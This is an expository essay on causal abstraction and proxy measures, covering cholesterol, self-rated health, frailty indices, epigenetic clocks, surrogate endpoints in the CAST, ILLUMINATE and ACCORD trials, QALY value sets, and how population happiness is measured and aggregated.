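Total cholesterol, T, would be a sound variable if LDL and HDL had the same effect per unit. If both coefficients were 0.1, the risk would be 10 + 0.1T whatever the mix of LDL and HDL. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a more general result for averages in linear models. If every detailed cause has the same total effect on the outcomes, a coarse model that relates the average of the causes to the average of the outcomes will be exact.

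Total cholesterol, T, would also be sound if every available treatment kept LDL at twice HDL, so that L = 2T/3 and H = T/3. The rise in risk from LDL would then cancel the fall from HDL, and the risk would be 10% whatever the total was. Changing total cholesterol with these treatments would make no difference to risk, but this would not hold for a new drug that lowered LDL alone. So whether a coarse variable is sound depends on what people can do, which can change when someone invents a new treatment.

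A variable can also be enough to predict one effect but not another. Spirtes and Scheines give a second version of their example in which a medium total cholesterol level means a 30% chance of heart disease, whichever kind of cholesterol is high. The total is then enough to predict heart disease, but not a different illness that HDL also causes in their example.

Total cholesterol is by definition the sum of its parts, so it doesn't cause them or result from them in the ordinary sense. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) points out that standard causal models can't represent this properly, because they would let us set LDL, HDL and the total independently. The paper extends these models to rule out impossible combinations. Health is related to the body in a similar way. If health supervenes on the body, a doctor can't improve a patient's health without changing something in her body.

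### Is "healthy" a sound variable?

In the toy body, a person is healthy if at least two of her three measures are in range. Suppose that each year one measure, chosen at random, goes out of range, or stays out if it was already out. If a doctor makes a woman healthy by bringing all three measures into range, she will certainly be healthy next year. If he brings only two into range, she has a 1/3 chance of being healthy next year, because she stays healthy only if the measure chosen is the one already out. So "make her healthy" has no single effect on next year's health, just as "set T to 150" has no single effect on risk.

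A slightly finer description solves the problem. A person counts as secure if all three measures are in range, precarious if exactly two are, and ill otherwise. A secure person will be precarious next year. A precarious person has a 1/3 chance of staying precarious and a 2/3 chance of becoming ill, and an ill person stays ill. These chances don't depend on *which* measures are in range, so a doctor predicting health in any future year can use these three categories instead of the eight bodily states.

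Geriatricians use frailty indices, which count how many of a list of health problems an older patient has, because the word "healthy" is too vague to show how well she would cope with an operation. A description of health can therefore be much less detailed than biology and still need to be more detailed than the everyday word.

Health can fail the test and still be worth valuing. The test matters when people treat health as a cause, such as when they try to be healthy now in order to be healthy later. If a person wants health only as a final result, its further effects don't matter to her, and her doctor only needs to know which treatments lead to a body she would call healthy. But most people want health partly for what it lets them do, so they may care how an instruction to make them healthy is carried out, even when every option satisfies it.

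### When the match is only approximate

Almost no everyday word could pass an exact test, so Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern extended the theory in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) to measure how far a coarse model's predictions can be from the detailed model's. In the two cholesterol cases, a model that predicts a 13% risk whenever T is 150 is wrong by three percentage points each time. In the toy body, a model that gives every healthy person a 2/3 chance of being healthy next year is wrong by 1/3, a much larger error.

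*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) also uses a measure of error. It starts from a type of abstraction that allows nearly any map from detailed to coarse models, even when they agree poorly, and the error measures how much they disagree. Neither approach determines how much error is acceptable. A public health official might tolerate an error of three percentage points when writing advice for millions of people, whereas a patient choosing between two drugs might not.

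Another way to deal with an ambiguous intervention is to average over the ways of carrying it out. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) treats a coarse intervention as a probability distribution over the detailed interventions that match it, weighted by how likely each would normally be. If three quarters of people with a total of 150 have the first cholesterol profile and one quarter have the second, "set T to 150" has an expected risk of

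0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 16 = 11.5%

This forecast is reasonable if the doctor's methods reproduce the usual mixture of profiles. It would be a bad forecast for a drug that always produced the second profile. A system that searched hard for new ways to reach a target would be especially likely to find unusual ones.

Some researchers now try to find good coarse variables automatically. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) looks for simple causal summaries of how AI systems trained by trial and error behave, and *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to discover abstractions instead of assuming them. But a detailed model can have many exact transformations, including ones that keep every variable as it is or only rename them. Rubenstein and colleagues say they offer no criterion for choosing among them.

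A patient can help determine how detailed a description of her health must be by saying which effects she cares about. If she wants to keep climbing stairs into her eighties, the description must at least be detailed enough to predict whether she will. She and her doctor can ignore any further detail that makes no difference to that or to anything else she wants.

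## Which biological measurements can stand in for health?

A woman who wants to keep climbing stairs into her eighties can't wait until then to find out whether her treatment is working. Her doctor has to rely on something he can measure now, such as her blood pressure. Some measurements predict later health very well, but a doctor who treats a measurement also needs to know that improving it will improve the patient's health. In several large trials, more deaths occurred among the patients whose measurements had improved.

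### Asking people how healthy they are

One of the best predictors isn't a biological measurement at all. Researchers ask people to rate their own health, usually as excellent, very good, good, fair or poor, and then record who dies. *Sex and All-Cause Mortality in the US, 1999 to 2019* reports these death rates per 100,000 person-years:

| Answer | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 687 | 510 |
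| Very good | 811 | 736 |
| Good | 1,312 | 1,125 |
| Fair or poor | 2,999 | 2,487 |

Much of this gap is unsurprising, since people with cancer usually know they are ill. But people who answer "poor" have about twice the death rate of those who answer "excellent" even in studies that adjust for other illnesses, disability and depression. Idler and Benyamini's review, *Self-rated health and mortality* (1997), had already reached a similar conclusion. In *Health Risk or Resource?* (2012), Bopp, Braun and colleagues followed 8,251 people in Switzerland from the late 1970s to 2008. The original answers still predicted deaths 30 years later, after adjusting for smoking, medical history, medication, blood glucose and blood pressure.

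Some studies find no link between self-rated health and mortality. *Self-Rated Health as a Predictor of Mortality in Older Adults* (Dramé, Cantegrit and Godaert, 2023) reviewed 26 studies, six of which found no association. Slides from the University of Pittsburgh describe an American study that, after adjusting for health status, at first found an association in men but not in women.

Idler and Benyamini considered several explanations. People may notice things that no researcher has measured, such as tiredness, or know that both their parents died young. They may also judge the direction in which their health is moving, so a man who has declined quickly may rate his health lower than one who has had the same test results for years. The belief itself may also matter, because someone who thinks his health is already ruined may not bother to take his tablets. Mood also affects the answers.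 In *Longitudinal Predictors of Self-Rated Health and Mortality in Older Adults*, Wagner and Short (2014) studied 17,930 Americans aged 50 or over and found that depression was the strongest predictor of how they rated their health. In *The Long Arc of Self-Rated Health Research*, Idler and Johnson (2025) report that people become more optimistic about their health as they age, and that in early studies doctors rated people's health lower than the people themselves did.

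If people are sensing bodily changes that doctors don't yet measure, better laboratory tests could eventually replace the question. But if the answer predicts death partly because of how people go on to live, even a perfect examination of their bodies today would miss some of what makes the answer predictive.

### Counting what has gone wrong

Kenneth Rockwood and Arnold Mitnitski developed the frailty index. To calculate it, a researcher lists at least 30 things that tend to go wrong with age, such as diabetes, a weak grip, an abnormal blood test or trouble getting dressed. Each counts as 1 if the person has it and 0 if not, with fractions for partial problems. The index is the total divided by the length of the list. A woman with eight full problems and four half problems out of 40 would score

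(8 + 4 × 0.5) / 40 = 0.25

In 2018 Gotaro Kojima and colleagues pooled studies of the frailty index and found that each 0.1 increase, or four more problems on a list of 40, was associated with about a 28% higher risk of death.

The index is a clear case of abstraction. Even if each of its 40 items is scored only as present or absent, there are 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and the index reduces them to 41 possible scores. It gives trouble with dressing the same weight as high blood pressure, which would be absurd as a description of what patients care about but works well enough for predicting deaths. Two patients who both score 0.25 may have no problem in common, so a doctor can't tell from the score what to treat.

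### Epigenetic clocks

Epigenetic clocks start much lower down, with DNA. Small chemical tags called methyl groups attach to DNA at places known as CpG sites, and the share of a person's cells with a tag at a given site can rise or fall with age. If m₁ is that share at the first site, m₂ at the second and so on, a simple clock is a weighted sum:

clock age = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + bₙmₙ

Suppose a clock has two sites, with b₀ = 20, b₁ = 50 and b₂ = −20. If 60% of a woman's copies of the first site and 30% of her copies of the second carry tags, her clock age is 20 + (50 × 0.6) − (20 × 0.3) = 44. If she is 40, her "age acceleration" is four years.

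Real clocks use more sites, and software picks the weights that give the best predictions for a training group. *Biological Age, Aging Clocks, and the Interplay with Lymphoid Neoplasms* describes two generations of clocks. First-generation clocks, such as Horvath's (353 sites) and Hannum's (71), mainly predict how many years a person has lived. The designers of second-generation clocks, such as PhenoAge (513) and GrimAge (1,030), used information about illness and death, and these clocks are more strongly linked to both. The same review cites an association between five extra years of age acceleration and about a 20% higher risk of death.

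A first-generation clock that predicted calendar age perfectly would give everyone an age acceleration of zero, so it would provide no information beyond calendar age. This is one reason why *Biological aging for the advancement of biogerontology* warns that a predictor of calendar age isn't necessarily a measure of ageing. It adds that for whole populations, calendar age is still the simplest and most robust predictor of age-related outcomes.

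Researchers also disagree about whether "biological age" is anything more than an aging clock's output. *Do we actually need aging clocks?* argues that nobody can observe biological age directly, so each new clock in effect defines its own. It lists tests a good clock should pass, such as predicting a person's remaining years and the onset of chronic diseases better than calendar age does. But two clocks could both pass and still give the same person different ages, and no further measurement would show which age was correct.

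Critics have also complained that clocks miss particular diseases. Skinner and Conboy expected the weights in a clock to match the changes that occur in conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis. *Epigenetic clocks and inflammaging* replies that this is unreasonable, because a clock that predicts age across many tissues isn't meant to detect every disease. Horvath's clock, for instance, doesn't show age acceleration in every cancer that becomes more common with age. The reply seems right about the clock's purpose, but someone who wants to stay healthy wants to avoid cancer whether or not it raises her clock age.

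A biological age reading that matches a person's calendar age may not indicate good health either. *Epigenetic Clocks, Resilience, and Multi-Omics Ageing* calls it a "normativity bias" to treat such a reading as healthy, since normal ageing involves decline. Boorse's theory faces the same objection because it compares a 75-year-old woman only with other women her age.

It is even less clear what a treatment achieves by lowering someone's clock age. Some changes in methylation damage the body, and others are adaptations that may protect it. A drug that reversed the protective changes could make a patient look younger by the clock but leave her worse off. *Aging as Loss of Biological Self-Correction* therefore recommends that trials also measure outcomes such as walking speed, grip strength and recovery from stress.

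### Surrogate endpoints

A trial that measures heart attacks or deaths may need thousands of patients and several years. Researchers can often finish sooner by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must be associated with the outcome, and the surrogate must capture the treatment's *whole* effect on the outcome. For a drug that suppresses irregular heartbeats, the last condition is

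P(death | heartbeats, drug) = P(death | heartbeats)

Once we know whether a patient has irregular beats, learning whether he took the drug shouldn't change our estimate of his chance of dying.

Suppose that 80% of untreated patients have irregular beats and that a drug cuts this to 20%. Suppose also that 10% of patients with irregular beats die, compared with 4% of the others. If the drug affects survival only through the beats, then the death rates are

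- without the drug: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8%
- with the drug: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2%

Now suppose the drug also harms the heart in some other way, which adds five percentage points to everyone's risk. The rate with the drug becomes

0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 9 = 10.2%

The drug suppresses irregular beats exactly as well as before, but more patients die with it than without it. Prentice's condition fails because, among patients with regular heartbeats, 9% of those treated die, compared with 4% of those untreated.

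Researchers can't check this condition without counting deaths, which they were using the surrogate to avoid. A surrogate that meets the condition for one drug may also fail it for another drug with a different side effect. Total cholesterol has the same problem, because the effect of reaching a target depends on how the doctor reaches it.

### Three trials

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, closely matched the second calculation. When it began in the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that they didn't know whether suppressing the extra beats would help. The researchers first tested the drugs on each patient. According to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, only patients whose extra beats could be suppressed were then randomly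 assigned to a drug or a placebo. So the surrogate had improved in everyone who entered the main trial.

NEJM Clinician (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia caused two thirds of the deaths. The drugs probably made fatal rhythms more likely while suppressing the milder irregularities that doctors could see on a recording. The researchers continued with a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that trial early too because of excess deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

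The ILLUMINATE trial, reported in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007), randomly assigned 15,067 people to take a statin either alone or with torcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL, or "good" cholesterol. Torcetrapib raised HDL by about 72% and lowered LDL by about 25%, and both changes looked beneficial. The researchers had planned to follow patients for four and a half years, but Pfizer stopped the trial after a median of 550 days because more patients taking torcetrapib had died. According to MDedge, the interim count was 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 with the statin alone. The final count was 93 and 59.

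Nobody is sure why torcetrapib killed people. It raised blood pressure, which seemed an obvious explanation, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose pressure rose more actually had a lower death rate. Other suspects were a rise in the hormone aldosterone and the way the drug raises HDL in the first place. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*, later tested a related drug that also improved cholesterol readings. After a median of 26 months, 12.9% of patients on the drug and 12.8% of those on placebo had suffered one of the cardiovascular events that the trial was counting. That suggests that torcetrapib's side effects weren't the only problem, and that raising HDL in this way did little good. (A third drug of this type, anacetrapib, did modestly reduce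 coronary events in a longer trial, though researchers mostly credit its effect on other kinds of cholesterol.)

The third trial, ACCORD, compared intensive and standard glucose control in 10,251 people who had type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Doctors track glucose with HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin that has glucose attached to it, which reflects the average level over the past few months. The intensive group aimed for an HbA1c below 6% and got down to about 6.4%, while the standard group aimed for 7.0% to 7.9% and got to 7.5%. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment after an average of three and a half years because more people in that group had died.

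| Trial | What the treatment improved | Deaths with treatment | Deaths in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Irregular heartbeats | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
| ILLUMINATE | HDL cholesterol | 93 of 7,533 (1.2%) | 59 of 7,534 (0.8%) |
| ACCORD | Blood glucose | 257 of 5,128 (5.0%) | 203 of 5,123 (4.0%) |

ACCORD is the hardest of the three to interpret because it tested a strategy involving many drugs. Dangerously low glucose that needed medical help was about three times as common in the intensive group, but later analyses didn't establish that this caused the extra deaths. Those deaths seemed to be concentrated among patients whose HbA1c stayed high despite intensive treatment. The intensive group also had fewer non-fatal heart attacks, and a companion study found that their eye disease progressed less often. This supports wanting steady glucose to protect one's sight.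 HbA1c can be a reasonable surrogate for that part of health even if it is a bad surrogate for survival.

### Why blood pressure works better

Blood pressure has a much better record. A 2016 analysis of 123 trials, with more than 600,000 participants, found that lowering systolic pressure by 10 mmHg reduced strokes by about 27% and deaths by about 13%. Some of the drugs in these trials make the kidneys remove more salt and water, while others relax the blood vessels or slow the heart. It's unlikely that such different drugs all prevent strokes through unrelated side effects, so the benefit probably comes from the fall in pressure itself.

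High blood pressure also strains and damages arteries, which plausibly explains how it causes harm. The evidence for HDL was never as varied. Observational studies had found that people with more HDL had fewer heart attacks, but in 2012 geneticists reported that people who inherit a variant that raises only HDL have about as many heart attacks as anyone else. High HDL may mostly have been a sign of other things that protect the heart.

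Even blood pressure only partly stands in for health. In ALLHAT, a large American trial, patients who took doxazosin developed heart failure about twice as often as those who took an older diuretic, although their blood pressures differed by only a few points. A doctor choosing between two drugs that lower blood pressure equally well would still want to see a trial that compared how often patients became ill.

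The CAST, ILLUMINATE and ACCORD trials are famous because their results were alarming, so they aren't evidence of how often surrogates fail. They do show that a measurement can predict death in untreated people and then mislead once doctors start to act on it. Non-biological measures can mislead too. Persuading patients to rate their health as "excellent" wouldn't lengthen their lives, and a hospital algorithm went wrong because it used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed.

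The trials don't refute the translation claim either. The harm in CAST was as biological as the benefit, and someone who knew everything the drugs did to a damaged heart could presumably have predicted it. Experts at the time didn't know enough to do so, and discovered the harm only by counting deaths.

### Turning a state of health into a number

Deaths are easy to count, but patients want to avoid other outcomes too. Fried and colleagues questioned seriously ill patients, and most said they would refuse a treatment that saved their lives but left them with severe cognitive impairment. A health service choosing between a cancer drug and a migraine drug needs a measure that covers both length and quality of life.

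The EQ-5D-5L is a widely used questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. For each dimension, the patient picks one of five levels, from no problems (1) to extreme problems or being unable to do the activity (5), which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states. A patient in state 21231 has slight problems with walking and usual activities, moderate pain, no problems with washing or dressing, and no anxiety or depression. The questionnaire has no questions about biology, so the cause could be arthritis or a failing heart.

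A value set then turns each state into a number, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), Donna Rowen and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults using time trade-off, in which an interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a worse state. If the answer is seven, the state is worth 7/10 = 0.7 to that person.

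When a state seems worse than death, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before it. If a person thinks ten years in full health followed by ten in the bad state are as good as four healthy years, the bad state gets a value of (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6. The value for extreme problems on every dimension was −0.567.

Each person valued only ten states, and the interviews covered 102 in total. A statistical model supplied the rest by estimating how much each level of each problem takes away from 1. Suppose that slight problems with walking cost 0.05, slight problems with usual activities 0.05 and moderate pain 0.10. State 21231 is then worth

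1 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.80

Multiplying the value of a state by the years someone spends in it gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years in state 21231 are 10 × 0.80 = 8 QALYs. If a treatment leaves the patient with only slight pain, worth 0.95, ten years become 9.5 QALYs and she gains 1.5. If the treatment costs £30,000, the price is £20,000 per QALY. (Economists usually count later years for slightly less, which this example ignores.)

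QALYs also reflect how secure a person's health is. A man with a tumour and no symptoms may be in state 11111, but he has fewer good years ahead of him. A treatment that gives him more good years adds QALYs.

### Same patients, different values

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs to advise the health service on which treatments are worth their cost. Until recently, NICE used values from interviews in the early 1990s. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, report that NICE switched to the new UK value set on 27 August 2026.

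This change makes it unusually easy to separate biology from valuation. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions with the new values, keeping the drugs, patients and trial results the same. The QALYs gained from cancer drugs rose by 12.5% on average, while those from drugs for other conditions that improve people's lives without extending them fell by 37.5%.

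The new values are mostly higher, especially for severe states, so the distance between a bad state and a better one has shrunk. Invented figures show why this matters:

| | Older values | Newer values |
|---|---|---|
| Bad state | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Better state | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Gain from ten years in the better state instead of the bad one | 2.0 QALYs | 1.2 QALYs |
| Gain from one extra year of life in the bad state | 0.50 QALYs | 0.65 QALYs |

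The measured benefit of a migraine drug that moves people from the bad state to the better one falls by two fifths, and that of a cancer drug that adds a year in the bad state rises by almost a third. Some pairs of states have swapped rank, so a change that used to count as an improvement now counts as a loss.

In its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), NICE argues that the new value set more accurately reflects what matters to people today, but accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could be worse off. In *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), Lamb warns that patients could lose access to some medicines. Lamb writes for the drug industry's trade body, which has an obvious interest in the matter.

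The change may not come entirely from the public's preferences. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* notes that mobility now counts for relatively less and anxiety or depression for more, but that the questionnaire and interview method also changed. Method clearly can make a difference. An earlier value set for England, which NICE declined to use because of concerns about its data, put 5.1% of health states below zero, compared with over a third in the set from the 1990s.

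The two most recent sets give almost the same average for the English population. But when Cheng and colleagues applied both to the same answers, people who rated their health as very bad averaged 0.313 under the England set and 0.243 under the new UK set.

The wording of the question matters too. Time trade-off asks people to imagine being ill themselves. OHE, a health economics research organization, points out that when researchers ask how the health service should treat people near the end of life, many favour improving their quality of life over extending it. The new values may shift NICE's decisions toward extending life. Cheng and colleagues also mention critics who doubt that one person's trade-offs can be added to another's.

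Even a physiologist who could predict exactly which of the 3,125 states each treatment would lead to couldn't calculate a QALY without asking people what they would give up. The value set is an average of their answers, so it may not suit a particular patient.

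## What does "a happy population" describe?

A minister who wants a happy population is describing millions of people at once. To arrive at that description, someone has to decide how happy each person is, given everything she feels and thinks, and then combine the results. Each step can reasonably be done in more than one way, and the choice can change which country or policy ranks higher.

### How happy is one person?

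Most large surveys ask people to rate their own lives. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by answers to a question called Cantril's ladder. It asks people to imagine a ladder where step 10 is the best possible life for them and step 0 is the worst, and to say which step they are on. Other surveys ask how satisfied people are with their lives, also from 0 to 10.

The ladder question seems to make people think more about money and status than the life satisfaction question does. In *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) compared the two using the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of about 200,000 people in 22 countries. In every country, life satisfaction had the higher average correlation with 11 other questions about such things as mental health, friendships and purpose in life. The researchers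 expect that switching to life satisfaction would considerably change the World Happiness Report's ranking, which Finland topped in 2026 for the ninth year in a row, and might draw more attention to countries like Indonesia and the Philippines.

Both questions ask people to judge their whole lives. Researchers can instead contact people at random moments and ask how they feel right now, but then the researchers have to combine the answers themselves. In 1996 Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman reported that patients who rated their pain during a colonoscopy later judged the whole procedure mainly by its worst moment and its last few minutes, and that its length made little difference. Suppose one patient rates her pain each minute as 2, 5, 8 and another rates hers as 2, 5, 8, 4, 2. The second patient has more pain in total (21 instead of 15). But if people remember the average of the worst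 and last minutes, the second patient will remember a 5 and the first an 8.

A minister who wants people to be happy could mean that they should have good moments or that they should judge their lives to be good. Measuring both more accurately wouldn't settle which the minister meant.

### What biology can predict

If a person's happiness is fixed by the state of her brain, a good enough brain scan might one day replace happiness questionnaires. Today's biological measures predict happiness poorly. Andrew Steptoe and colleagues found in 2005 that middle-aged London civil servants who felt happier over a working day produced less of the stress hormone cortisol. But cortisol also changes with sleep and the time of day, so a single reading is weak evidence of how happy someone is.

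Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that a measure accounts for. In 2022 Scott Marek and colleagues looked for links between brain scans and psychological traits in thousands of people. The strongest link they could replicate had a correlation of 0.16, and 0.16² is about 0.026, or less than 3% of the differences. (They studied mental abilities and psychiatric symptoms, so the figure for happiness could be somewhat different.)

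Genetic tests do no better. A 2016 study of almost 300,000 people, led by Aysu Okbay, produced a genetic score that accounted for about 1% of the differences in well-being. Twin studies suggest that genes account for roughly a third of those differences, so the score still misses most of the genetic influence.

These low figures are consistent with happiness depending entirely on the body. Everyone who answers a survey has a working brainstem, so having one doesn't explain any of the differences between respondents, even though nobody could be happy without it. Better measures may also raise the figures. But researchers choose and test these measures by comparing them with what people report, so they need to decide which reports count as happiness before they can look for it in a scan.

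### Total, average and distribution

The second step is aggregation, which can hide differences a minister may care about. The table compares three towns. The first two have the same average, and the third is the first town after a newcomer who answers 4 has moved in.

| Reading | Question it answers | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 8, 8, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | How much happiness is there? | 20 | 20 | 24 |
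| Average | How happy are people on average? | 5 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Share below 4 | How many people are doing badly? | None | Half | None |

When the number of people is fixed, the total and the average rank outcomes in the same order. They can rank policies differently when those policies affect how many people there are, as the newcomer shows. Totals also need a neutral point, the score at which a life is neither better nor worse than not existing. If it is 2, the newcomer adds 2 points of value, and if it is 5, she subtracts 1. Samuelsson, Dupret and Kaiser, writing for the Happier Lives Institute, note that comparing the quality of people's lives requires only that people use the scale in the same way and that its steps are equal. Weighing quality of life against the number of people also requires the neutral point, and they say evidence on all three is critically scarce.

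The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that judging by the total has the disturbing implication that a large enough population whose lives are barely above neutral would be better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy. The average avoids this, but oddly, it can rise without anyone becoming happier. If the two people who answer 2 leave the second town, its average rises from 5 to 8.

A distribution-sensitive reading takes account of how happiness is spread. Counting the people below a threshold is one way to do this. Another is to give extra weight to gains by the unhappy, for example by averaging the square roots of the scores and squaring the result:

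((√8 + √8 + √2 + √2) / 4)² = 4.5

By this rule, the second town is only as good as one where everybody answers 4.5. A different rule would give a different figure, and which rule someone chooses depends on how much more they think it matters to help the unhappy than the happy.

Real countries can tie too. In *The Global Flourishing Study*, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) gave each participant a flourishing score from 0 to 10 by averaging their answers about happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships. They also calculated a version that added two questions about money worries.

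| Country | Average without money questions | Standard deviation | Average with money questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 7.63 | 1.30 | 7.55 |
| Egypt | 7.63 | 1.46 | 7.32 |
| Brazil | 7.63 | 1.72 | 7.02 |

If the scores without the money questions followed a bell curve, about 2% of Poles and 6% of Brazilians would score below 5. These figures are rough because real scores are probably skewed. Someone who cares most about people who are doing badly therefore has a reason to prefer Poland's result. Adding the money questions also breaks the tie, and whether to add them is part of the first step, deciding what counts as a person's flourishing.

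Even "inequality" is ambiguous here. Without the money questions, India's scores have a larger standard deviation than Japan's (2.03 compared with 1.79), but Japan's have a higher Gini coefficient (0.17 compared with 0.15). The Gini divides the typical gap between two people by the average, and Japan's average is much lower. Dividing by the average makes sense for income, where zero means no money, but on a happiness scale, numbering the same answers from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10 would lower every country's Gini.

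Pooling data from many countries can hide as much variation as pooling data from many people. Across all 22 countries, married people score higher than single, never-married people, 7.34 to 6.92, but in India and Tanzania they score lower, by 0.39 and 0.35 points respectively. These are only associations, but an Indian official who relied on the pooled figures would get even the direction wrong.

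### Bond and Lang's objection

So far we have averaged happiness answers as if they were heights or weights. A more basic objection is that the answers only give an order. Suppose a survey has three answers, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Everyone in group A answers 2, while half of group B answers 1 and half answers 3, so both groups average 2. If we change the top number from 3 to 5, group B's average rises to 3, above group A's. If we instead change the bottom number from 1 to −2, group B's average falls to 0.5, below group A's. Both changes keep the answers in the same order, so we can't tell from the order alone which group is happier on average.

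Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, show that standard statistical models don't escape this problem. These models often assume that answers reflect an underlying level of happiness that follows a bell curve. Let group A's curve have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and group B's have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1.5. Group A looks happier. But if we replace every level h by eʰ, which keeps everyone in the same order, a group's mean becomes e raised to the power μ + σ²/2, where μ and σ are its old mean and standard deviation:

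- group A: e^(1 + 0.5) ≈ 4.5
- group B: e^(0.8 + 1.125) ≈ 6.9

Now group B looks happier. Bond and Lang proved that some relabelling of this kind can reverse the ranking unless both groups have exactly the same spread. They also reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability. Their tests rejected the assumption that different groups use the answers in the same way. Bond told Purdue University (2019) that people who give the same answer may differ in how intensely they feel, which these studies can't measure.

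This objection is closely connected to the choice of a distribution-sensitive reading. Someone might take square roots because they think a step near the bottom of the scale is a bigger change in how a person feels, or because they think all the steps are equal but it matters more to help the unhappy. The calculation is the same either way, so we can't use survey answers to tell the factual belief from the value judgement. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* reports that findings depend heavily on either what we believe about the underlying distribution of happiness or how we choose to evaluate a society.

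One reply is to use medians. In the bell curve example, group A's median is higher before and after the change, because relabelling doesn't alter who is in the middle. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) argues that reading earlier estimates as statements about medians is enough to remove the reversals. This works, but it changes the question, because a median doesn't show how unhappy the least happy people are. Five people who answer 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 have the same median as five who all answer 5, and a minister who cares about misery would want to tell the two groups apart.

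### How often do findings reverse?

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, accept that relabelling can reverse many results and ask how extreme it has to be. They measure this with a number, C, based on the gaps between neighbouring answers:

C = standard deviation of the gaps / largest standard deviation they could have

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. Labelling three answers 1, 2 and 5 gives gaps of 1 and 3, so C = 0.5. The labels −2, 2 and 3 give C = 0.6. The two groups' averages were equal, so a much smaller change could have put either group ahead. Relabelling 3 as 3.1, for example, would have been enough to break the tie.

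To find out which values of C are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the US and UK to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Participants then placed the eleven possible answers along a line to show how far apart they had considered them to be. The average C was between 0.15 and 0.20, and hardly anyone's was above 0.5. People might be wrong about how they use a scale, so the researchers also compared people's ratings of how tall they were with their actual heights. This gave a C of about 0.14.

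They then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. Some relabelling could reverse the direction of about 60% of them, but only about 25% if C stayed in the realistic range. Most of these estimates were for background variables such as age, and the papers never printed them. Realistic relabellings reversed almost none of the statistically significant estimates that the papers discussed, but about 15% of the significant ones could lose their significance.

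Relabelling can't reverse some results. If one group has a larger share of people above *every* possible cut-off on the scale, its average will be higher however we number the answers. In a survey of 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur found that unemployment went with a smaller share of people above every cut-off, after adjusting for other differences such as age and education.

The size of an effect on satisfaction is much less certain than its direction. If the steps on the satisfaction scale are equal, the same survey implies that a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. If the steps are unequal to a realistic degree, the figure could be anywhere between $186,000 and $312,000. A minister can therefore be fairly confident that unemployment makes people less satisfied and still not know whether to spend his budget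 on jobs or tax cuts.

Lang told Medical Xpress (2019) that governments should instead look at suicide, longevity, illness and damage to the environment. These are easier to count, but they are surrogates for happiness, as cholesterol is for health, and people can live long lives without enjoying them much.

### Causes that only comparisons between populations reveal

Understanding what makes each person happy may not be enough to make a population happy. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained how this can happen with disease. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) separates the question of why some people in a population get a disease from the question of why the disease is common there. High blood pressure was common among London civil servants and absent among Kenyan nomads. A researcher who compared the civil servants only with each other might find out why some had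 higher pressure than others but miss what had raised the pressure of the whole group.

Rose imagines a country where everyone smokes 20 cigarettes a day. Studies of individuals there would suggest that lung cancer is a genetic disease, because only genes and other differences in susceptibility would separate the people who got it from those who didn't. The twin studies of happiness have the same limitation. If genes account for a third of the differences within a country, long working hours could still be making nearly everyone in it less happy.

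Flourishing scores differ a lot between countries. Excluding the questions about money, Indonesia averages 8.47 and Japan 5.93. Some of this gap may come from how people use the scale, and countries differ in too many ways to tell from the gap what causes it. But genes don't seem to be the main explanation for such gaps. In 2018, the World Happiness Report ranked countries by the happiness of their immigrants, and the order was nearly the same as for people born there.

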